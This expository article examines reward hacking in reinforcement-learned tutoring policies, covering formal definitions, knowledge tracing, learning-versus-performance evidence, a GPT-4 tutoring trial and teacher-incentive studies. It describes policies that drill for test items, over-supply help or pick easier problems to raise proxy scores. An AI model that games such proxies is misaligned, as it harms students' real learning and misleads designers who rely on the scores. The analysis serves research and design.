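# Reward hacking in learned teaching policies: raising test scores without learning that transfers

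## What is a learned teaching policy, and when does it hack its reward?

A learned teaching policy is a rule that a tutoring program uses to decide what to do next, including which problem to set, whether to hint or explain, and when to move on. Reinforcement learning produces this rule. A program tries teaching actions, receives a number (the reward) for what follows, and adjusts the rule towards actions that brought higher rewards. Richard Smallwood described a teaching machine of this kind in his 1962 doctoral dissertation. Developers now use the same approach to train both programs that choose the order of exercises and conversational tutors built on language models.

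The reward must be something a computer can record, such as a test score, minutes of activity or a rating, but the goal is usually for students to be able to use what they learned on tasks nobody taught them. A recorded quantity that stands in for the goal is called a proxy reward. Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its proxy reward through behaviour that doesn't help students reach the goal, or that sets them back.

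### Teaching as a decision process

Researchers usually write the teaching problem as a Markov decision process, a model of choices made in sequence, where each choice changes the situation in which the next one falls. It has five parts. The states $S$ are the conditions a student can be in, such as knowing or not knowing each skill. The actions $A$ are what the tutor can do. A transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ moves a student from state $s$ to state $s'$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to each step, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps available. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and its value is the total reward it can expect to collect:

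$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Training is a search for a policy with a high $J$.

*Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction* (Atkinson, 1972) set out most of this. It lists four things a designer must specify before deriving the best way to teach something: a model of the learning process, the admissible instructional actions, the instructional objectives, and a scale that assigns costs to the actions and payoffs to the objectives. The learning model supplies the states and transitions, while the objectives and scale together define the reward. The horizon is not on the list because it comes from the task. In a German vocabulary lesson, for example, Atkinson fixed the number of trials in advance.

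Atkinson's reading example shows how much the results depend on the objective. A school has a fixed amount of computer time to divide among first graders, and each child's end-of-year reading score follows the curve $P(t)=\alpha-\beta e^{-\gamma t}$. Here $t$ is the child's time on the computer, $\alpha$ the highest score the child could reach, $\alpha-\beta$ the score with no computer time, and $\gamma$ the rate of progress. Atkinson calculated the best division of time under several objectives, keeping the children, the learning model and the available actions the same. Maximising the class average gave a predicted average 15% above that of an equal split, but the variance of the scores grew by roughly 15% because the fast learners pulled ahead. Maximising the number of children at grade level cut the variance by 10% but lowered the average. A compromise maximised the average on the condition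 that the spread be no wider than it would be without the computer. It raised the average by 8% and cut the variance by 6%. These were predictions, and no school had yet tried the compromise.

Atkinson also wrote that costs and returns are easy enough to assign in the short term but "virtually intractable over the long term".

### What the tutor cannot see

A tutor sees a student's answers but cannot directly observe what the student knows. Students may slip on skills they know or guess correctly on skills they don't. Atkinson called the state of learning "imperfectly observable", and the resulting model is now called a partially observable Markov decision process. Unlike a plain Markov decision process, it does not assume that the tutor can observe the state. The tutor instead acts on an estimate of the student's knowledge, which it revises after every answer.

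Knowledge tracing is the standard way to form that estimate. Its simplest Bayesian version treats a skill as either learned or not and needs four numbers, which van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, sets out: the probability that the student knew the skill at the start, the probability $l$ of learning it at each practice opportunity, the probability $g$ of guessing right without it, and the probability $s$ of slipping despite having it. If $p$ is the current mastery estimate, a right answer changes it to

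$$p'=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)g}$$

and a wrong answer changes it to

$$p'=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)(1-g)}$$

The model then adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill, so the new estimate is $p'+(1-p')l$. Van de Sande illustrates the equations with a starting probability of 0.36, a guess rate of 0.3, a slip rate of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.1. One right answer raises the estimate to 0.68, a second to 0.88 and a third to 0.96. A wrong first answer lowers it to 0.13. Many tutoring programs count a skill as mastered at 0.95, so three right answers in a row would be enough.

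The mastery estimate depends only on the student's answers and the four assumed numbers. Suppose a policy picks items so easy that students without the skill get 80% of them right, while the model still assumes 30%. Three right answers would still raise the estimate to 0.96, though a student who knows nothing would get all three right about half the time. The same would happen if a conversational tutor gave away the answers. The model also assumes that students never forget a skill once they have learned it. A policy rewarded for high mastery estimates is therefore optimizing a proxy for learning, even though the estimates come from a statistical model.

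Reinforcement learning also needs far more trial lessons than most schools could supply, so developers often train and test policies on simulated students, which are statistical models or language models. *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, for instance, replaces slow, laborious classroom trials with computational models that learn from interactions with a tutor. Errors in the simulation carry over to the policy trained on it.

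### Scores, gains and transfer

The commonest way to measure learning is to test students before teaching (the pre-test) and again afterwards (the post-test). A raw difference between the two treats a student who began at 90 out of 100 unfairly, since only ten points were left to win. The normalized learning gain corrects for this by dividing the rise by the largest rise that was possible:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{post}-\text{pre}}{100-\text{pre}}$$

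A student who goes from 40 to 70 has a gain of 0.5. The physicist Hake used this measure to compare 62 introductory physics courses with a total of 6,542 students. The 14 traditionally taught courses had an average gain of 0.23.

Hake calculated the gain from class averages. PhysPort's *Normalized gain* explains that many people instead calculate each student's gain and then average, and that the two results can differ a good deal in small classes. If one student rises from 20 to 40 and another from 80 to 100, the class averages give a gain of 0.4, but the average of the individual gains is 0.63, because each point of improvement by the stronger student counts four times as much. A policy rewarded on individual gains could therefore earn more reward by spending its time on students who were already close to full marks.

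Neither version covers tasks outside the test. Transfer is the use of what one has learned on tasks that were not taught. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) distinguishes near transfer (from one school task to a highly similar one) from far transfer (from school subjects to settings outside school). The line between them is not sharp. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) sets out nine dimensions along which transfer can vary and rejects any single estimate of how large far transfer is. So a claim that a policy improved transfer means little unless we know what the new task was and how it differed from the old ones.

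Performance during the lesson is also a poor measure of learning. In Atkinson's vocabulary experiment, the goal was for students to do well on a test one week after the lesson. The successful strategy produced an unusually high error rate during the lesson, so a reward for correct answers at that stage would have counted against it.

### Opposite rankings

The first formal definition of reward hacking came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if at least two of the available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, come out in opposite order:

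$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress to anyone watching the proxy, and is a loss.

A hypothetical tutor has ten sessions with a student. Each session spent drilling test items adds 4 points to the post-test score and 0.5 points to performance on unfamiliar problems (transfer). Each session spent teaching the underlying method adds 3 points to both. Ten sessions of method therefore give 30 points of score and 30 of transfer, while ten sessions of drill give 40 and 5. A policy trained on the score ends up drilling in every session, because switching a session from method to drill adds 1 point of score and the reward doesn't count the 2.5 points of transfer lost.

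Most pairs of proxy and goal are hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a policy may take its actions with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is the same for every policy and so useless for training. The reasoning is easiest to follow for policies that toss a weighted coin at the start and then stick to one of two plans. Suppose the proxy and the goal never disagree, and the coin decides between a plan that is best on both measures and one that is worst on both. As the probability of choosing the best plan rises, both values climb steadily from bottom to top, so any third plan ties with the coin policy at one probability on the proxy and at one probability on the goal. If those probabilities differed, a coin policy with a probability halfway between them would beat the third plan on one measure and lose to it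 on the other, so the measures would disagree. The two probabilities must therefore match for every plan, which means the proxy and the goal rank all plans alike.

The result changes when the list of permitted policies is finite. Some useful proxy that differs from the goal then always exists, but it has to be chosen with care. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of them is safe in their sense, but rewarding it for only one is not, because cleaning that room alone then outranks cleaning the other two. In this example, omissions are harmless as long as everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing kept. A post-test that samples a few types of exercise and leaves out retention, explanation and use in new settings is unlikely to meet that standard.

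But a hackable reward is not necessarily hacked, because the definition requires only that a reversed pair exist, and training may never come near it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that hackability does not settle whether the policy one actually gets does good or harm. Determining that requires looking at where training leads.

### Why a correlated proxy fails when maximised

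Designers use test scores as a proxy for understanding because the two go together across ordinary students and lessons, and up to a point, raising one also raises the other. Suppose that before training, the invented tutor wastes four of its ten sessions, drills in three and teaches the method in three, and that a wasted session adds nothing to score or transfer. Across those ten sessions, score and transfer correlate at about 0.48, so someone inspecting the logs could fairly conclude that the score was a reasonable proxy for transfer.

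| Plan for the ten sessions | Score | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: 4 wasted, 3 drill, 3 method | 21 | 10.5 |
| Partly trained: 5 drill, 5 method | 35 | 17.5 |
| Score maximised: 10 drill | 40 | 5 |
| Transfer maximised: 10 method | 30 | 30 |

Training first fills the wasted sessions, and both the test score and transfer rise. Once no wasted time remains, the policy can raise the score only by turning method sessions into drill, and transfer falls below where it began. Score and transfer were correlated mostly because of the difference between working and wasting time. Near the top of the score range that difference is gone, and trading method for drill raises the score while lowering transfer.

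Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general geometric explanation of this pattern. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.) Each possible policy is a point in a solid with flat faces, and the point's coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each reward is a direction through the solid. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's is under 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction inside the solid also increases the goal reward. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along the face to keep increasing the proxy reward, and this new direction may reduce the goal reward. For the invented tutor, the angle is about 65 degrees and the face is the set of plans with no wasted session.

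Such a fall is common but not inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on proxies of varying accuracy in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They drew the rewards at random, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen to a tutor.

Whether the invented tutor hacks its reward depends on which activity raises the score most per session. If teaching the method added 5 points instead of 3, the score-maximising policy would teach the method throughout and reach 50 and 30, and the proxy would do no harm. If the method added 3.9, the policy would drill in all ten sessions to gain an extra tenth of a point in each.

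*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies compression as the general cause of reward hacking. A proxy gives different behaviours the same score, and optimisation pushes policies to exploit the differences it misses. A post-test compresses in this way whenever it gives a memorised answer and a reasoned one the same mark. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that compression leads to reward hacking only if the lost information matters and the optimiser can exploit its absence.

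Economists have studied a version of the ten-session problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would give up curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in writing and speaking to teach the narrow basics on the test. In the paper's model, a flat wage can be the best contract when some of the work is hard to measure. The same remedy would fail for a learned teaching policy because it learns nothing from a constant reward, whereas a teacher on a flat wage may still have their own reasons to teach well.

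In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the economic model to AI systems. They assume limited effort, diminishing returns, and an evaluation that misses some of the qualities the designer cares about. Under these assumptions, they prove that an optimised system puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the designer would want. The invented tutor neglects such qualities completely because its returns never diminish, but with diminishing returns the neglect can be partial. Their model also treats the effort put into each quality as separate, so it leaves out the hopeful case in teaching, where one activity raises both the score and transfer.

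### Weak policies and gaming students

A tutor whose students do badly on new problems may be weak rather than hacking its reward, and telling which requires both its score and its transfer. Suppose the invented tutor wasted eight sessions and taught the method in two. It would reach 6 points of score and 6 of transfer, so its students would do about as badly on new problems as the drilling tutor's, who reach 5. But its score would also be low, so it would be weak, not hacking. More training would probably improve it, whereas more training of the same kind is what spoiled the drilling tutor.

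*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this distinction into its definition of hacking. A proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some base policy, meaning the behaviour the designer had in mind or already had in use. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This excludes mediocre results that are still above the base policy's, as well as the results of optimising a reward that was never related to the goal. The drilling tutor is hacking under this definition, since 5 points of transfer is less than the 10.5 it started from. If the comparison were with no teaching at all, the same 5 points would count as an improvement. For a tutoring system, the sensible comparison is the teaching its students would otherwise have received, which is harder to beat than no teaching.

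*Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) defines reward hacking in tutoring as earning a high reward while violating a set of limits on the teaching, such as a minimum of mental effort asked of the student. A policy with a low reward therefore does not count as hacking, however poor its teaching is. But the limits partly concern the tutor's conduct, and mastery is estimated, so a policy could break some of the limits and still teach something that transfers.

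Students can also game a tutoring system, for instance by exploiting its feedback to reach right answers without doing the thinking. Olukola and Rahimi, who cite work by Ryan Baker and colleagues on the habit, describe it as the student-side counterpart of reward hacking. It can happen even with a tutor whose rules a person wrote by hand and which has no reward to maximise. Gaming and reward hacking can look the same in the records, as a run of right answers from a student who knows little. They can also reinforce each other. If some students click through hints until the answer appears, a policy rewarded for right answers may come to offer those students more hints, so the policy gets more reward and the students get more answers without thinking.

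## Why can test scores rise without learning that carries over?

A student can answer correctly throughout a lesson and retain very little of it, even if neither the student nor the tutor is exploiting anything. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance from learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary changes in knowledge or behaviour that appear during practice or straight after it, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support later retention and transfer. Any reward a tutoring program collects before the student logs off measures performance.

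### Practice that looks worse and works better

Learning can continue after performance has stopped improving. In a 1929 experiment by Krueger, some people stopped studying a list of words as soon as they could recall all of it, while others went on to do the same number of trials again. Those who continued remembered more of the words on tests up to 28 days later, although their practice scores could not rise any further. A policy rewarded for improvement within the lesson would get no extra reward for assigning the additional trials.

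Some ways of practising raise performance but lower learning, which is a more awkward finding for tutors. The best documented is massed practice, which repeats one thing many times before moving to the next. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) had people learn to calculate the volumes of four differently shaped objects. One group did four problems on the first shape, then four on the next, and so on, while another group worked through the shapes in a mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed-order group solved more a week later.

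In a block of problems of the same type, students know which formula to use before they read each problem, so they practise only putting numbers into it. In a mixed set, they must first work out which formula fits, as they must on a later test. Memory seems to work in a similar way. In a theory that Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992, each memory has a retrieval strength, meaning how easily it comes to mind now, and a storage strength, meaning how well established it is. Under this theory, practice adds more storage strength when retrieval is harder, so repeating an answer a few seconds after seeing it adds little.

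The timing of the test can therefore decide which method looks better. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment by Thompson, Wenger and Bartling (1978) that compared repeated study with repeated self-testing. After five minutes, the restudying group recalled 50% of the material and the self-testing group 28%. Two days later, they recalled 23% and 25%. A policy rewarded on the five-minute test would learn to prescribe restudying, even though its 22-point advantage was gone two days later. Other experiments found a clearer reversal. Wheeler, Ewers and Buonanno (2003) ran a similar comparison with a 40-word list. After a week, people who had only studied had lost about 75% of what they had recalled at five minutes, while people who had tested themselves had lost about 30%.

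An immediate post-test can also miss a difference in retention. Bloom and Shuell (1981) had high school students learn French vocabulary either in one 30-minute session or in 10 minutes on each of three days. Both groups did almost equally well on a test right after their last session, but a week later the students who had spread out their study remembered more words.

Practice that produces more errors can also lead to better transfer. Van Merriënboer, de Croock and Jelsma (1997) taught people to find faults in a simulated chemical plant. Those who practised on highly varied problems made more errors during practice than those who practised on similar ones, but solved more new problems on a later test. Rewarding a teaching policy for correct answers during practice would therefore push it towards less varied problems.

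Much of this evidence comes from short laboratory tasks, such as recalling lists or moving an arm to a target, with delays of mostly days or weeks. Difficulty is also not valuable in itself, since a student who cannot solve any of the mixed problems learns little from them. Asking students which method works would not settle the matter, because 93% of undergraduates in a survey by McCabe (2011) chose massed over spaced study as the better way to learn. A policy rewarded for student ratings could therefore make the same mistake as one rewarded for right answers.

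### How much help to give

Help during practice can also raise scores without improving later performance. In a 1968 experiment by Baker, people learned to track a moving target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding them. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a comparable result in one-to-one teaching from Wood and Middleton (1975), who observed adults teaching young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from adults who gave just enough information for the next move. Three adults relied almost entirely on demonstrating the whole solution and asking the child to copy it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

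Too little help also fails, because a stuck student may give up or spend the hour on a mistake. Koedinger and Aleven (2007) gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the problem of how much help to give and how much to withhold. McLaren explains in *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning* that help lets struggling students move forward when they need it, but that students may lack the skill or motivation to use it well.

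A toy calculation gives the shape of the problem. Suppose the tutor supplies a share $h$ of each solution, and that a student who would solve the problem alone with probability $a$ finishes it with probability $a+(1-a)h$. Suppose also that students learn only from problems they finish, and in proportion to the share of the work they did themselves. Learning per problem is then

$$L(h)=\big(a+(1-a)h\big)(1-h)$$

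For a student who would solve 30% of the problems alone ($a=0.3$), learning rises from 0.30 with no help to 0.36 when the tutor supplies about 29% of the solution, then falls to zero when the tutor supplies all of it. A weaker student with $a=0.1$ learns most when the tutor supplies about 44%. A student who would solve at least half the problems alone learns most with no help. But for all of these students, the practice score keeps rising with more help, and it reaches 100% when the tutor supplies the whole solution and learning is zero.

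LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* argues that supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery should look for the level of help that suits the goal and what the student already knows, because their long dispute will not end with one side proved right. A rule that maps a student's state of knowledge to an amount of help is a teaching policy, so reinforcement learning would be a natural tool for finding one if the reward measured learning. If the reward is practice success instead, more help always earns more reward, so the policy faces no trade-off even though learning still depends on the right level of help.

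### A trial that took the help away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of two AI tutors with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Both tutors ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. The plain chatbot had a short prompt containing the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The guarded tutor's prompt also contained the correct solution and common mistakes, supplied by teachers, and an instruction to give hints step by step without ever providing the full solution.

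Bastani and colleagues assigned each of about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 to one of three groups. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. A teacher first reviewed a topic. Students then worked on practice problems with the plain chatbot, the guarded tutor, or only their notes and textbook, depending on their group. Finally, every student took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem in concept, so the exam tested near transfer. Independent graders marked the practice problems and the exam, and both counted towards students' grades.

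The table adds each tutor's estimated effect to the average for the students who had no AI, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Guarded tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. The plain chatbot ranks above the textbook without AI on practice scores but below it on exam scores, and this kind of reversal makes a proxy hackable. Nobody had trained either tutor to raise practice scores, so this was not reward hacking itself. But a developer who used practice scores to choose between the plain chatbot and no AI would have picked the chatbot, which harmed learning, and training a policy on those scores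 would automate that choice.

Students seem to have copied the chatbot's answers rather than learned wrong methods from it. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, ten times apiece, it was right only 51% of the time, and its errors lowered students' practice scores. If students had absorbed its faulty reasoning, errors of logic on a practice problem should also have lowered scores on the matching exam problem, but they had no detectable effect there. Arithmetic errors, which high school students could have caught, hurt practice scores about as much as errors of logic, which also suggests copying. Students' messages fit this explanation too, since users of the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer, while users of the guarded tutor increasingly offered their own attempts.

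Models have become far more accurate since 2023, but greater accuracy might not have helped these students learn. For problems the chatbot always got right, the estimated gain in practice scores was 0.36, nearly three times the average gain. The estimate for the exam was a loss of 0.035, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A more accurate chatbot could therefore widen the gap between practice and exam scores by giving students better answers to copy.

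Students did not notice the harm. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so it too measured performance by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition, and the trial could not show how long the loss lasted. The trial also covered only one school. More recent evidence is mixed. FutureEd reports that *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* summarises four randomised trials of AI-assisted tutoring platforms and takes an encouraging view of them.

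### Teachers judged by scores

Schools were rewarding human teachers for test scores long before developers began training tutors on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed how such a reward can pull effort away from everything the test leaves out. Suppose a teacher divides time between $t_1$, spent on what the test measures, and $t_2$, spent on what it misses. How burdensome the teacher finds the work depends only on the total, $t_1+t_2$, and the teacher likes the job enough to work some number of hours for a flat wage. Under that wage, the teacher has no reason to prefer either use of those hours, and so is willing to divide them as the school asks.

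If the teacher now earns a bonus for each hour of $t_1$, moving an hour from $t_2$ to $t_1$ takes no extra effort and earns the bonus, so the teacher moves every hour, however small the bonus is. With a larger bonus, the teacher works longer but still spends no time on $t_2$. The result is this extreme because the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. If time spent on tested material also made the untested teaching easier, the bonus could increase both. So we can't tell from economic theory alone whether score-based pay harms broader learning.

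*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomized trial of prizes for teachers in rural Kenya. Starting in 1998, a Dutch charity offered prizes for two years to teachers at 50 schools, which the researchers had picked at random from 100. The prizes included suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a typical monthly salary, and depended on average scores in the district's government exams. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away, the formula gave every absent pupil a very low mark, 15 out of 100 in most subjects, compared with about 25 for random guessing.

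By the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.215 standard deviations higher than in the comparison schools. (A standard deviation measures the spread of pupils' scores, and a gain of 0.1 takes an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) About two thirds of the increase came from more pupils sitting the exam. Exam attendance rose by 7 percentage points, but the dropout rate did not change. A pupil who turned up and guessed would have raised the formula score without learning anything, so the rule against one way of gaming the scheme had given teachers an easy way to earn credit by getting more pupils to sit the exam.

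Scores on the government exam also rose among pupils who took it, by 0.136 standard deviations. The estimated effect was close to zero on a separate exam that the charity gave pupils, which carried no prizes. The government exam was mostly multiple-choice, while the charity's exam that year mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks. Gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that pupils had learned how to answer that kind of question. After the prizes stopped, the gain on the formula fell to 0.026, and the remaining exam gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

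Teachers' behaviour supports the same conclusion. They were absent about as often as before, roughly one day in five. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference from the comparison schools. The number of exam preparation sessions did increase.

The comparison between exams is weaker than it looks, because the difference between the 0.136 gain on the rewarded exam and the zero gain on the unrewarded one is not statistically significant. The estimate for the unrewarded exam is also compatible with a modest gain of up to about 0.1, and there is no clear evidence that pupils lost anything. The case against the scheme rests on the attendance effect, the question formats, the fading gains and the extra coaching, which all point in the same direction.

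Education researchers use the term score inflation for a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in the achievement they are supposed to measure. It can be hard to detect from the scores alone. Education Next gives the example of a testing programme that leads every school to spend three weeks on test preparation. Differences in scores between schools would still closely track differences in real achievement, yet every school would have lost three weeks of useful teaching. If the preparation adds five points to everyone's score, the correlation between score and achievement does not change. A developer who validates a test by checking that stronger students score higher would miss this inflation.

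In Kenya, the results that weren't rewarded stayed roughly flat. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, found a case where good scores went with worse results later. At the US Air Force Academy, the registrar randomly assigns students to professors within each core course, and all professors teaching a course use the same syllabus and exam. Students must then take more advanced courses, whether or not they liked the first one. Carrell and West could therefore use the records of 10,534 students to estimate each professor's effect on marks in the introductory course and on the same students' later performance.

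Students who did unusually well under a professor in the introductory course tended to do worse in the follow-on courses. Students of less experienced instructors without doctorates did better at first and worse later. Student ratings were higher for professors with better initial results and lower for those with better later results. The introductory calculus professor who ranked last on students' later achievement ranked seventh best on their initial achievement and sixth best on student ratings, so a school choosing staff by either of those two measures would have kept that professor.

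The physicist Chad Orzel, in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, describes the overall negative correlation as small, so the calculus professor is not a typical case. The study did not vary anyone's pay, so it cannot show that a reward caused the pattern. Professors saw the common exam in advance, and some could have spent more of the course than others preparing students for it. Alternatively, demanding professors may have given students study habits that helped them later. In either case, end-of-course exam results could not identify which teaching best prepared students for the next course.

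### Why India's results were different

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a trial in government-run primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, where teachers earned bonuses for improvements in their pupils' test scores (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, *Teacher Performance Pay*, 2011). After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.28 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.16 in language, according to the 2009 working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009).

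These gains extended beyond what teachers could drill. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both mechanical questions, which they could answer by rote, and conceptual ones. They also did better in subjects that earned no bonus. Bonuses improved scores more than extra school resources of similar value did. A later follow-up, *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011), found that pupils who had spent all five years of primary school under individual teacher bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language. Score inflation that faded like Kenya's would be unlikely to produce these five-year gains, and it could not easily explain the gains in unrewarded subjects.

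Teachers did not come to school more often in either country. J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarises trials of anti-poverty programmes, attributes the gains in India mainly to more and better teaching by those who were present. In Kenya, the visible change was in exam coaching. A simple regression on Glewwe and colleagues' data suggested that coaching sessions raised exam scores much more than teacher attendance did. The regression was not an experiment, but if it was right, Kenyan teachers chose the quicker way to win a prize. The Indian teachers may have been using their ordinary teaching time badly, so that using it properly was enough to earn the bonus.

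The tests probably mattered too. India's included conceptual questions that counted towards the bonus, so teachers could earn only part of it by having pupils practise set answers. There was more to gain from exam technique in Kenya, where the tests were multiple-choice. The two kinds of effort may also have been complements in India, because a child with better basic skills, such as reading, can also learn more from a science lesson.

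The difference in who received the money is a less convincing explanation. Kenya gave prizes to whole schools, while India tried both individual and group bonuses. Individual bonuses raised scores more over two years (0.27 standard deviations against 0.16), but group bonuses still worked. Nobody has combined Kenya's prizes with India's tests, so we don't know how much each difference matters.

The Indian result shows that rewarding scores does not always corrupt teaching. A score can be a useful target if teaching the subject is also the easiest way to raise it. But a learned policy can search for easier methods in more ways than a village teacher can, and it may try thousands.

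### Ranking pupils on a new test every year

School systems usually want to compare this year's scores with last year's, so they reuse questions or keep the same format. That makes the next test predictable, and teachers can prepare pupils for the test instead of the subject. To reduce the incentive to coach, Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose a reward that doesn't require comparing scores between years.

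Their scheme places each pupil in a comparison set with similar pupils taught by other teachers. They all take the same test at the end of the year, and each teacher's pay depends on where his or her pupils rank within their sets. Ranking pupils doesn't require a common scale from year to year, so the authorities can write an entirely new test each year. Ranking also makes it pointless to manipulate the reporting scale.

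Under certain conditions, this kind of contest also produces the right amount of effort. Suppose each of $N$ teachers has one pupil in a comparison set, and a pupil's score equals the teacher's effort $e$ plus luck. A teacher earns an amount $\pi$ for every rival's pupil that his or her own pupil beats. When all the teachers work equally hard, a small increase in one teacher's effort raises the chance of winning each comparison at a rate $f(0)$, where $f$ is the probability density of the difference in luck between two pupils. Teachers keep adding effort until the extra pay no longer covers the extra cost, $c'(e)$:

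$$(N-1)\,\pi f(0)=c'(e)$$

If one more unit of effort is worth 1 to society, the authority can set $\pi=1/[(N-1)f(0)]$. Teachers then choose the efficient level of effort, where $c'(e)=1$.

A trial in 216 schools in western China gives the idea some practical support. *Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2016) compared pay by percentile with bonuses based on class averages or on average gains over the year. Pay by percentile worked better than either, and pupils across the class benefited.

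But the equation contains only one kind of effort, and that effort always raises learning. The multitask problem arises when a teacher can also spend time on things that raise only the score. New questions make it useless to memorise last year's answers, but if every test is multiple-choice, pupils can still benefit from learning to guess well. Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, therefore argues that tests need to vary in format as well as in their questions. Varying both would still not help with qualities that no version of the test covers, or with material that pupils cram for the test and forget within months. The Air Force calculus professor's students did well on the course exam, and the problem became visible only in their later courses.

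When teachers are ranked against each other and all coach equally, coaching doesn't change their ranks, and the ranks don't show how much their pupils learned. Barlevy and Neal therefore propose tracking achievement with a separate test that doesn't affect pay. Neal also recommends this, because teachers have no reason to coach for such a test. This separation is harder to keep for learned policies, because a developer who repeatedly keeps policies that do well on the separate test and discards those that do badly is also rewarding high scores on that test.

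## What do lesson-sequencing policies learn when rewarded for speed, completion or engagement?

A program that sequences lessons makes dozens of decisions before any exam, so developers often reward it for something they can record along the way, such as how quickly students finish a problem, whether they complete a level, or how long they keep working. Good teaching can improve all of these, but so can making the work easier.

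### Faster problems and more completed levels

*ADVISOR* (Beck et al., 2000) describes a program that learned how to teach within AnimalWatch, an arithmetic tutor for schoolchildren. Its goal was to minimise the time students spent on each problem, and it did so in a test with grade-school students.

Students who understand a method work faster, so good teaching would shorten the time per problem. Easier problems and fuller hints would shorten it more quickly. Suppose a week of good teaching cuts the time for a two-step problem from 60 seconds to 50, while a one-step problem takes 20 seconds on the first day. A policy rewarded only for speed would switch to one-step problems. We therefore can't tell from the shorter times in AnimalWatch whether students learned more arithmetic.

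*Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes teaching policies rewarded for completion in Refraction, an online puzzle game about fractions. Players split laser beams to send the right amount of power to each spaceship. Many quit early, so the researchers wanted a policy that would keep them playing. The game has seven early concepts, each a set of two to four levels meant to teach one skill. At six points the policy chooses the next concept, so it leaves one of the seven out.

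The policy earned 1 point for each concept a player completed after the first. The last concept counted only if the player also finished a test level. Mandel and colleagues considered it impractical to measure total learning because players could leave at any moment. They argued that nobody learns from a game without engaging with it, and that finishing a set of levels takes some mastery of the concept. They acknowledged that players could eventually get through most levels by trial and error, which is one reason the first concept earned nothing.

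They trained the policy on the records of about 11,300 people who had played the concepts in random order. To predict how a new policy $\pi$ would do without trying it on anyone, they reweighted those records:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,t})}{q(a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,t})}\,r_{i,t}$$

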